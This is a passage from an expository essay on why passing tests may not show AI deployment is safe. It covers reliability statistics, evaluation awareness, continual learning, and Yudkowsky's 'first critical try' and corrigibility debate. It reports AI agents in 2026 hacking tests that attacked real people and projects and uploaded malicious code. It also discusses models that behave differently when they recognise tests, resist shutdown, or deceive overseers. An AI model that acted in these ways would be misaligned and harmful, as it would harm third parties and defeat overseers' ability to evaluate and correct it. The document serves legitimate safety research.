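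The figure for 31°F extrapolates 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. The usual approximation gives a 90% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 5.9 damaged rings, which assumes the formula is right. Michael Lavine (1991) objected in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated With Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* that models which fit the earlier flights about equally well can give very different predictions at 31°F. For example, a curve that matches the fitted one down to 53°F and stays flat at colder temperatures fits the 23 flights exactly as well, but predicts only 1.6 damaged rings.

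NASA could have decided to delay the launch without knowing which rule was right. If cold never makes an O-ring safer, the risk at 31°F was at least as high as at 53°F, where the model predicts damage to one ring in four. Waiting for a warmer day was acceptable under either rule, and a delay was minor compared with the risk of launching. Under the classification, the shift was manageable because NASA had a fallback, even though it could not tell from the data how the joints would behave.

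Dalal and colleagues knew that temperature had mattered when they chose their variables, so the analysis looks easier than it would have been beforehand. But the engineers had raised the same concern before the launch, with experimental evidence to support it. In Thiokol's 1985 laboratory tests, an O-ring at 75°F lost contact with the surface it was sealing for 2.4 seconds when the gap widened. At 50°F, it had still not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. These tests provided information that the flight records lacked, without putting anyone at risk.

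### What to check, and in what order

A researcher could start with the cheapest checks and use their results to decide which of the others are worth the cost.

1. **List the conditions the system will meet.** Use a deployment sample if there is one, or a forecast, such as a launch temperature or a calculated trajectory. It remains an assumption that the list is complete.
2. **Compare them with the training data.** Look at the range of each important variable before training a classifier to separate the samples. A clear difference is a finding. The absence of one is not, because a rare or subtle change may escape the test.
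3. **Search for rules that fit the data but disagree in the new conditions.** Train rival models for this purpose, and include simple rules that specialists consider plausible. If the rivals disagree, the data alone do not settle the answer. If the search finds no disagreement, it remains an assumption that the correct rule was among those considered.
4. **Look for an action that is acceptable under every remaining rule.** If delaying or stopping is safe, the researcher may not need to know which rule is right. Whether the fallback works in the new conditions needs its own test.
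5. **Run the safe experiment on which the rival rules disagree most.** It remains an assumption that the experiment resembles the deployment in the respects that matter.
6. **Ask whether the right answers could change while the inputs look the same.** No unlabelled sample can rule this out. Without labels from the deployment itself, the answer has to come from knowledge of the cause, such as the laws of physics or the reason why people chose the old labels.

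If two plausible rules still require opposite actions after the fifth step, and the wrong action would be irreparable, the researcher can offer at most a probability for each rule. If both rules fit the data equally well, those probabilities come from the prior, and the researcher should say so to the people who decide whether to deploy.

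## Why passing tests may not show that deployment is safe

A system that has passed every safe experiment its developers can run may still fail in deployment. Its failures may be too rare to appear in the tests, or it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. It may also keep learning after the tests and become a different system from the one that passed them.

### How much a failure-free record proves

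Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. It passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5% for some value of p, a perfect record would be surprising, and testers can reject that value. The largest p they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np is about −ln 0.05, which is very nearly 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

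p ≈ 3/n

For example, 3,000 trials without a failure support a rate below one in 1,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

A 99% chance of surviving 10,000 decisions requires a risk of about one in a million per decision, and showing that the risk is this low takes three million failure-free trials. Showing that a deployment of any length has a total risk of at most 1% takes a failure-free test about 300 times as long as the deployment.

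Life-critical software often has to meet much stricter targets. Showing that software fails less than once per billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour missions. If the system just meets this target, testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

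Fixing faults during the test does not make the test short enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli used data from earlier experimenters, who had removed faults from six programs one at a time. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 fixes. But the later faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years. Across the six programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

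Systems that make few decisions are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli doubt that this helps much in practice, because such systems usually take longer to process each input and testers have to check whether each answer is right.

Another idea is to run two separately written programs, because one mistake can disable two identical units, as it did with Ariane 5's guidance units. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 comes from a mistake that both teams made, both programs fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is 100 times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can justify assuming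 independence at such low rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art. They argue that the difficulty is more often in showing that a system meets these requirements than in building one that does.

Driverless cars have a less extreme target, but testing them on the road still takes too long. About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least this safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) find that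 some comparisons with human drivers would take hundreds of billions of miles, and conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence.

A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in less than two months, but the company would already have deployed the cars by then, so this evidence comes too late for developers who have only one chance to deploy.

### When the trials do not resemble deployment

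The 3/n rule applies only if the trials come from the same conditions as the deployment. If D is the total variation distance between the test and deployment inputs, the bound on the failure rate in deployment is 3/n + D. Suppose one deployment input in 1,000 is of a kind never tested. Even after a billion failure-free tests, the failure rate in deployment could still be one in 1,000. A statistical test for shift can easily miss a difference this small.

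The trials also have to be independent. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, running one scenario a million times counts as a single trial. The guidance software's good record on Ariane 4 was weak evidence about Ariane 5, because the Ariane 4 flights followed trajectories that were similar to each other and unlike Ariane 5's.

### Evidence from how a system is built

Engineers usually have more evidence about a system than its test record. They can inspect its design, prove that parts of its code meet a specification, and check how carefully the team worked. This *structural evidence* may make them confident that the software contains no dangerous fault. If the probability that it contains none is θ, the system has at least a probability θ of surviving a deployment of any length.

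Conservative Bayesian methods combine structural evidence with a test record. The engineers state θ, but make no assumption about how often the system fails if it does have a fault. If that failure rate is p, the probability that a system which has passed n trials will pass m more is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The engineers then use whichever p gives the lowest result. If θ is 90%, a system that has passed n trials has at least a 97.4% chance of passing another n, and at least a 92.7% chance of passing another 10n. Someone who had no structural evidence and considered every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely before the test would put these chances at only about 50% and 9%.

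Nearly all the improvement comes from θ, so the result is misleading if engineers are overconfident when they choose θ. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) observes that expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are very improbable are often wrong. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes validating assessments of fault-freeness, which would give engineers a better basis for choosing θ.

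Structural evidence can also depend on an incomplete specification. The specification for Ariane 5's guidance units left out the rocket's trajectory, so a proof that the software met the specification might not have exposed the fault. A trained network may have no specification to prove anything against, because the right behaviour may be defined only by examples.

Some engineers think the obstacles are overstated. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that test results cannot support the reliability figures required in avionics, but questions whether the software needs to be so reliable. If a back-up usually stops a failure from becoming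 an accident, and engineers fix each fault after it first appears, even a moderately reliable program may cause few accidents over its lifetime. A single-chance deployment can include a back-up, but if the first failure ends the attempt, engineers cannot fix the fault in time.

### Forecasting failures that the test is too small to contain

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the behaviour they are looking for. Even if the test produces no failures, these estimates can show which queries are most likely to cause one.

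They convert each of the ten highest probabilities p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that the highest score should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the test results and extend it to the number of queries in deployment.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 100,000 has a probability of about 2%.

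To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then measured how likely several Claude models were to give specific harmful information in response. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were this close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the results instead of only the riskiest ones.

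They also used multiple-choice questions, asked under many different standing instructions, to forecast whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when no instruction in the test had made the harmful choice more likely than not. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. A model's answers to these questions also may not match what it would do as an agent.

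This method makes much better use of a small test than counting failures does, but a tenfold error is large when one failure is fatal, since a forecast of 2% could mean a true probability of 20%. Jones and colleagues checked deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and they assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same distribution. If users start to ask a new kind of question, the trend found in the test may not apply.

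### Recognising a test and behaving differently

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's ability to tell a test from real use. This ability does not invalidate a test if the system behaves the same way in both. A learner driver knows the examiner is in the car, but the driving test is still informative unless the driver is much less careful when alone.

If a system's behaviour does depend on whether it recognises a test, many of the tests may be uninformative. Suppose a system recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real. In 1,000 tests, only about 100 can reveal the problem, and the system has a 37% chance of passing them all. If it does, testers who count all 1,000 would put the failure rate below 0.3%, when the true rate in deployment is 1%. From the 100 informative tests, they could conclude only that the rate is below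 3%. If the system recognised every test, it would pass any number of them.

Whether a system can recognise a test depends partly on how realistic the test is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, checked whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. AISI found no confirmed sabotage. It also checked how realistic the test was, and found that none of the models could reliably distinguish records of the simulated work from records of real deployment.

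Small clues can still reveal to an agent that it is being tested. In another AISI experiment, researchers put an open-source agent in an isolated test environment and tried to hide where it was. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that the agent nonetheless identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

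A system could also pass a test without recognising that it was being tested. In November 2025, after an earlier round of the sabotage tests had found no sabotage, UK AISI warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success. Such a model would pass any test, however realistic, that gave it no good opportunity for sabotage.

None of this evidence about recognition shows that recognition changes how models behave. To show that, researchers have to change the signs that a situation is real, keep the rest of the task the same, and see whether the model's actions change.

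### The AI Security Institute incident

Two sets of accidents in 2026 gave researchers a chance to do such experiments. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the agents had taken 19 actions to try to hack outsiders. They had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake online identities. The project's developer refused the code, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found no resulting harm.

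At first AISI could not tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real. It published a fuller analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on 23 October. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. They then edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. When they asked it separately whether continuing would be harmful, it often said yes, but its written reasoning justified the attack by concluding that the target was simulated.

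Anthropic investigated four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises after being told that they had no internet access. In the most serious, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating that everything was simulated. Anthropic then re-ran the model from points in the record with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

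Other models reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. For this model, permission seems to have mattered more than whether the target was real. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports a similar contrast from Anthropic's replay of the AISI incident. In runs from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

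These experiments show that what a model says about its situation can be a poor guide to what it will do. In July, Anthropic concluded from the models' reasoning that they attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements alone. A model may have decided on the attack before finding a reason for it. AISI also cautioned that written reasoning alone cannot establish what drove a model's actions, and that its analysis covered only cybersecurity tests.

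Evaluation awareness is usually a concern because a system might behave better in a test than in deployment. In these incidents, models whose outputs described the situation as a test did real damage or tried to. Anthropic suggests that one possible cause is that many training tasks take place in simulations, so models may tend to treat unclear situations as simulated. A habit that is harmless in a simulation can then carry over to a real situation that resembles one.

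Improvements in newer models are hard to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise with no solution within the rules and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they said the environment was fake, which it was. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in its replays, but also said more often that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate may reflect better judgement, better recognition of tests, or both.

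Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It says that designing tests that represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem.

### Systems that go on learning after the test

A test measures a system as it is at the time. Developers of large language models normally train a model, fix its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), test it, and release it unchanged. Under *continual learning*, the model's weights keep changing as people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how such a model could drift from the version that evaluators approved.

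Its example is an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to help with attacks when evaluators test it. After deployment, users often object to its refusals, many for legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from what satisfies its users, it may gradually refuse less, even though nobody has tried to corrupt it. It may also learn new ways to attack software from security researchers, which would make the test of its abilities out of date too.

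Retraining can repair the effects of distribution shift in a low-stakes setting, but each round also produces an untested system. When one error can end the deployment, a bad update may be that error, as it was for Viking 1.

Developers could reduce this problem by limiting how much each update changes the system. Suppose 3,000 failure-free trials support a failure rate below 0.1%, and each daily update changes the system's behaviour on at most 0.01% of inputs. After 100 days, the bound has risen to 1.1%. The Oxford initiative suggests such limits, with a new evaluation whenever the system has drifted too far from the version that passed. It also suggests logging what the system learns and separating the parts that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that keep learning. None of these methods is mature, and keeping the average change small is not enough if the few inputs affected are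 the dangerous ones.

A system that learns from all its interactions also learns from continuous testing, so it could learn to recognise the tests, or to pass them without becoming safer. The initiative hopes that developers will instead be able to check whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour survive each update, but current methods for finding such mechanisms assume that the model does not change.

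The initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most advanced models. An agent that keeps notes or retrieves documents can also change its behaviour over time, without any change to its weights. Developers can delete a harmful document more easily than they can remove harmful behaviour from the weights.

### What more testing can reduce

Of the three problems, uncertainty about rare failures is the one that more testing reduces most directly. Doubling the number of failure-free trials halves the 3/n bound, as long as the trials resemble the deployment. But the number of trials needed can exceed what anyone has time to run.

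If a system recognises its tests, running more tests of the same kind adds little evidence that deployment is safe. Developers need tests that are harder to distinguish from real use. They also need experiments that vary the cues suggesting real use to see how the system responds, though these can cover only the cues developers think to vary.

If a system keeps learning after release, extra testing beforehand provides no information about its later versions. Testing after each update can help, but only if no fatal error occurs before the next test.

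Staged deployment can partly address all three problems, because real use provides more trials, in real conditions, on the current version of the system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying more on it, together with live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Anthropic reviewed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Staged deployment requires early failures to be survivable and later stages to resemble earlier ones. A system that gains new powers only in the last stage may meet neither condition.

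## Whether aligning superintelligent AI allows only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues that *superintelligent* AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, would not meet the conditions for staged deployment. He says people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". He made this argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), available on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, and defended it at length in 2026.

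A try is critical if its failure rules out another try. Suppose an asteroid will hit the Earth in ten years. Building a shield close to the Earth is a critical try, because nobody can find out whether the shield works until the asteroid arrives. Sending a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid is not critical if there is time to see the result and send another.

### Four premises

Yudkowsky does not number his premises this way, but the argument needs four:

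- **Power:** at some point, AI systems become able to cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo.
- **Finality:** if alignment fails in such a system, the catastrophe follows and nobody gets another try.
- **Difference:** all the evidence from before that point comes from systems and conditions that were safe, and these differ from the dangerous ones in ways that matter.
- **Shortfall:** people do not understand AI well enough to work out from this evidence how a system will behave once it is dangerous.

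Power and Finality together imply that the first deployment at that level is a single-chance deployment, but not that it will probably fail. The James Webb telescope had one chance and worked. In a war for survival, each side may have only one chance, and one of them usually wins. An AI system that tried to seize power might also have only one chance, if people would shut it down after a failed attempt.

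If Difference is also true, developers need not only good test results but also a reason to think the results will carry over. Shortfall is the claim that they have no such reason. Even if Shortfall is true, lacking a reason to expect success does not give them a reason to expect failure. Yudkowsky's reason to expect failure is that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources, hide its intentions and avoid being switched off, so a system with the wrong goal is dangerous by default.

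A forecast of catastrophe also depends on somebody building the system despite the risk. Yudkowsky expects this because computer chips are everywhere and knowledge of the methods spreads. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so one company holding back would only delay the problem.

He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future that described the simple methods that work. He also thinks they could find those methods themselves within a century if they had unlimited retries. His claim is therefore weaker than the impossibility results for learning under distribution shift, because he does not say that alignment is impossible. Nobody has proved that every possible method fails, so the case remains open under the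 classification above.

### The Maginot Line

Yudkowsky's main example, besides the spacecraft Viking 1 and Mars Observer, is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began to build along its borders in 1929. The French had learned from the First World War and wanted to stop Germany from winning before their own troops could reach the front. They left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they calculated that an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it. In May 1940 the German army got through fast enough to defeat France, and the French could not go back to 1929 and extend the line.

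Yudkowsky imagines a French official who denies in 1929 that the country has only one chance. The official argues that soldiers will fight many battles and France will not fall when it loses one. The official also expects the invasion to be gradual, with one battalion crossing the border after another, so the army can learn as it goes. This is a *fallacy of composition*, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. France could keep fighting after losing many battles, but it could not refight the war if it lost. Similarly, a new company can redesign a shoe many times, but it usually cannot start again once its investors' money has run out.

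The official is right that the invasion would be gradual, but that helps only if the defenders can correct their mistakes faster than the attackers exploit them. The line took years to build, and the German army got through the forest in days.

The example illustrates Finality well, but it is weaker support for Shortfall. The forts did much of what their planners wanted, which was to push a German attack north into the Low Countries, where the Allied armies could meet it. French war games had also suggested that an army might come through the Ardennes, but the high command disregarded the results, much as NASA failed to act on the evidence it had before the Challenger launch. If France had taken the war games more seriously, it might have defended the forest without having to learn from the invasion first.

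### Why safe tests differ from dangerous use

Developers have to train a system in conditions where it cannot do great harm, because they cannot teach it to be safe by letting it kill people and then correcting it. Its alignment then has to carry over to conditions where it could do great harm. Yudkowsky expects the shift between these conditions to be large. A more capable system has more options and may reason in new ways, so a problem that developers fixed in a weaker system can return in another form.

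Some situations may already be dangerous the first time they arise. A system can seriously consider overpowering its developers only once it expects to succeed. Developers can imitate that situation in a test, but Yudkowsky expects training on such imitations to produce shallow fixes that a much more intelligent system would break. He compares the problem to finding someone to trust with a billion dollars. Lending people ten dollars is a poor test, because someone who would steal the billion has good reason to return the ten. Unlike the weather on Mars, a person or an AI system may respond to the difference between the test and the real situation.

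*AGI Ruin* roughly estimates how many alignment problems appear late. One alignment problem is that a system may deliberately look more aligned than it is. If this problem appears about as early as a typical one, about half the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after it. Developers could try to produce the later problems early in a laboratory, but to succeed they have to foresee every dangerous problem, create a realistic version of it, and find a solution that still works when the real one arrives.

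The chance of success depends heavily on how many problems appear late. Suppose there are ten problems, each fatal if it is still unsolved when a system becomes dangerous. Developers solve all the early ones by trial and error. For each late problem, they have a 90% chance of success at each of three steps: foreseeing it, reproducing it and finding a solution that lasts. This gives them about a 73% chance of solving any one late problem. Their chance of solving all ten problems is therefore about 73% if only one appears late, but about 21% if five do.

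### Learning from failures that people survive

Paul Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they cannot learn anything about it from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal by ordinary trial and error. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, adds that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch and fix the problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people still get to learn from failures that do not destroy humanity, and that they might catch AI systems trying to take over.

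These objections concern Difference and Shortfall. Someone can accept that the first dangerous system allows only one try and still expect good evidence before that system arrives.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this. *AGI Ruin* itself says that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems". But being able to learn from these systems doesn't mean people will learn enough. France learned a lot from the First World War and was still defeated by Germany in 1940.

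Critics respond that if both sides agree that researchers can learn something from earlier systems, they disagree about how much of it carries over to later ones, which no historical analogy can measure. Careful people who had studied a problem for years failed with the Maginot Line and Mars Observer but succeeded with the James Webb telescope. To choose between these precedents, researchers need evidence about AI itself, such as how many alignment problems appear in weak systems and how often a solution still works in the next, more capable one.

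In the calculation above, Marks's point would move deception from the late problems to the early ones. The security incidents of 2026 give both sides some support. After AI agents attacked real systems, people noticed, survived, and changed their methods, as Carlsmith would expect. But Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious, and those models were far less capable than a superintelligence.

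Yudkowsky rejects critics' frequent claim that he wants to solve alignment by pure theory. He says mathematics cannot prove an AI system safe in the real world, because training conditions differ from those in use. He thinks engineers succeed at single-chance projects by attempting only those for which they already have a well-understood design. They can launch a space probe because known physics implies that it should work if nothing surprising happens. They would refuse to release a contagious virus meant to stop ageing, because nobody knows what a working one would look like. He puts superintelligence in the same class as the virus.

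### Whether the first dangerous failure has to be final

Some critics object to the word "first" because they would call the attempt that ends human control a last try. They argue that today's AI systems are already fairly general, cannot overpower humanity, and have improved step by step, so people will make many attempts at aligning general AI before any system is more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

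This is a good reply to the claim that the first general AI system will be fatal, but Yudkowsky's claim is about the first *dangerous* system, however many safe ones come before it. The number of earlier systems matters only to the extent that they resemble the dangerous one. Practice at deflecting small asteroids, for example, may be of little use against one too large for all the world's nuclear weapons to deflect.

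If capabilities rise gradually, developers may face a series of critical tries, each with a more capable system, and would have to pass all of them. If each new system carries a 10% risk of an irreparable failure, the chance of surviving 20 of them is about 12%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with every new system, the chance of surviving all of them stays above about 81%, however many there are. Gradual progress helps if what developers learn from each system lowers the risk by more than the next system's added capability raises it.

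"One try" can also refer to society's decision to adopt AI. Once AI is in use everywhere, people may be unable to withdraw it, just as they cannot withdraw electricity or the internet. Critics answer that this is true of most important technologies and so is no special reason for alarm about AI. Even if the decision is irreversible, people might still be able to repair its consequences, as electricians replace dangerous wiring. Wide deployment gives people a single chance only if it also takes away their means of correcting AI systems, as in Christiano's picture of a world that gradually drifts out of human control.

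Another objection to Finality is that many misaligned systems would not try to seize power. A system might instead cheat on its tasks or behave confusedly in unfamiliar situations, and its developers could then retrain it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first very powerful system is misaligned, and a 20% chance that a misaligned one tries to seize power and succeeds. The risk of catastrophe from this cause is then 6% rather than 30%. Yudkowsky would put the second figure much higher, because he thinks that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power. That reasoning applies less clearly to a system that only looks for shortcuts in the task in front of it than to one that pursues long-term goals in the outside world.

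Others hope that if there were several AI systems and one went wrong, the rest would stop it. Yudkowsky replies that this is a plan for avoiding the catastrophe, so if it fails, there is still no second try. He also argues that superintelligent systems would probably cooperate with one another and leave people out. In his example, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips checks a machine designed by another whose only goal is to make staples. The designer promises half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that the promise is binding, it has a reason to approve a design that is fatal to humanity.

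The paperclip example assumes systems that can reason reliably about each other's code, which Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences can't do. Mutual checks might therefore work during the period when developers still have time to learn. Even then, the checkers need to fail in different ways, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, as Ariane 5's two guidance units did.

### How trial and error can fail without a sudden jump

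Yudkowsky's argument depends on the moment when AI becomes dangerous. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) several ways trial and error can fail without any such moment. Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth expects people to survive if this works for AI alignment, so he wants researchers to focus on the cases where it does not.

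The process fails if people train a system to hide its problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors. The customers have as many problems as before, but the executive no longer sees them. He argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that rewards a model for answers people approve of, has the same effect. It fixes some faults but also favours faults that people systematically overlook. Training selects for whatever gets past the reviewers, so this can happen even if the model is not clever and does not intend to deceive.

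People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and publishes the plans. Nobody asks whether the design can easily be turned into a bomb, so the system doesn't mention that it can. The AI has done exactly what the user wanted, but the result may be irreparable. A failure can therefore be final even if no AI system tries to seize power.

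Asking a second AI system for advice may not help someone who cannot judge the answer. Wentworth compares such a person to a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the enemy is performing a ceremony to see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, and testing the claim means mixing explosives himself.

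Harm can also appear too slowly for ordinary tests to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have needed to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the damage to people's health. This example gives Finality less support, because the feedback came very late but did lead countries to ban leaded petrol.

Wentworth's advice on where to concentrate depends on how much research can achieve in each case. Suppose there is a 60% chance that trial and error works and a 40% chance that it fails, and that people survive 98% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second. The first case then contributes 1.2 percentage points to the overall risk, and the second contributes 28. Research on the second case could remove a share of its risk about 23 times smaller and still be equally valuable. Critics doubt that the advantage is so large in practice, since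 technical fields make most of their progress by iteration. They also note that a field can allow a little trial and error or a lot, and that researchers can sometimes restate a problem to test ideas on small examples. If this works for alignment, researchers do not have to choose between the two cases.

### Corrigibility

An AI system is *corrigible* if it lets people change its goals, retrain it or switch it off, and does not deceive them to prevent this. Corrigibility is a response to Finality because people could still correct a corrigible system even if it were powerful enough to stop them.

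Corrigibility also reduces how much developers have to get right in advance. Suppose a safe system needs 20 properties, and developers have a 95% chance of getting each one right. They have only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right at the first attempt. If corrigibility is one of the 20, and developers can use it to repair errors in the others before those errors do irreparable harm, the chance of success rises to 95%.

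Christiano has suggested that corrigibility might strengthen itself. Even a rough model of the developers' preferences would include their wish for the system to have a more accurate one, so the system should help them improve it. A range of imperfect systems would then move towards the same good result. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, has a similar plan in which the system's only ultimate goal is to give its human overseer more power to direct and correct it.

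Yudkowsky doubts that corrigibility would last in a very capable system. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot fetch coffee, for example, once it is off. Researchers at MIRI looked for, but did not find, a mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown itself. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares training for corrigibility to teaching a system arithmetic and then insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might make the system answer 555 in familiar exercises, but if it really understood arithmetic, it would probably answer 444 elsewhere.

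*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects more specifically that repeated testing stops helping once developers have fixed every problem they can see. Its example is a shipbuilder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The tests soon reveal every leak, and most of the remaining work is to calculate how the ocean differs from the lake, for example by estimating the greatest force of the waves and testing each component against it.

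The AI equivalent of the storm is a system that has helped run ten large research projects, improved its own design with the engineers' approval, and thought carefully about its own motives. Some faults would not be visible until then. A system may have a wish that it ignores as long as the wish looks unattainable. Or it may defer to an imagined overseer only on questions where it believes the overseer knows more, so that it stops deferring as it learns. A system cannot warn its developers about faults that it has not discovered itself.

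The shipbuilder can calculate stresses because engineers understand steel and waves, but AI developers lack a comparable theory of how training affects behaviour in conditions very different from those in training. They can usually remove bad behaviour by adding examples of it to the training data, but they cannot easily tell whether they have removed the cause or only taught the system to pass their tests. If they move through the shift slowly and train the system at every stage, they may see more of the problems, but at some stage the system may be capable enough to hide the ones that remain.

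The essay concludes that a corrigible system developed in this way is almost certain to lose its corrigibility. This estimate comes from imagining many possible designs and looking for faults that tests would miss, and the essay acknowledges that people who look for such faults may overestimate how likely they are. The ship example supports a more modest conclusion, that developers need some way to predict what they cannot test. Better methods of examining a system's internal workings might provide one by revealing faults before they affect behaviour. According to the essay, such improvements raise the chance of success, but the benefit will probably level off quickly.

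### Iterative deployment and the pauses of 2026

AI companies have mostly relied on learning from use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science in which the company learns from *iterative deployment*, not just from theoretical principles. OpenAI releases a series of increasingly capable models, watches how people use them, and applies what it learns to the next. This method addresses Shortfall and provides evidence that laboratory tests cannot. But it works only while each release is survivable, and it gives developers no direct experience of a system that could do irreparable harm.

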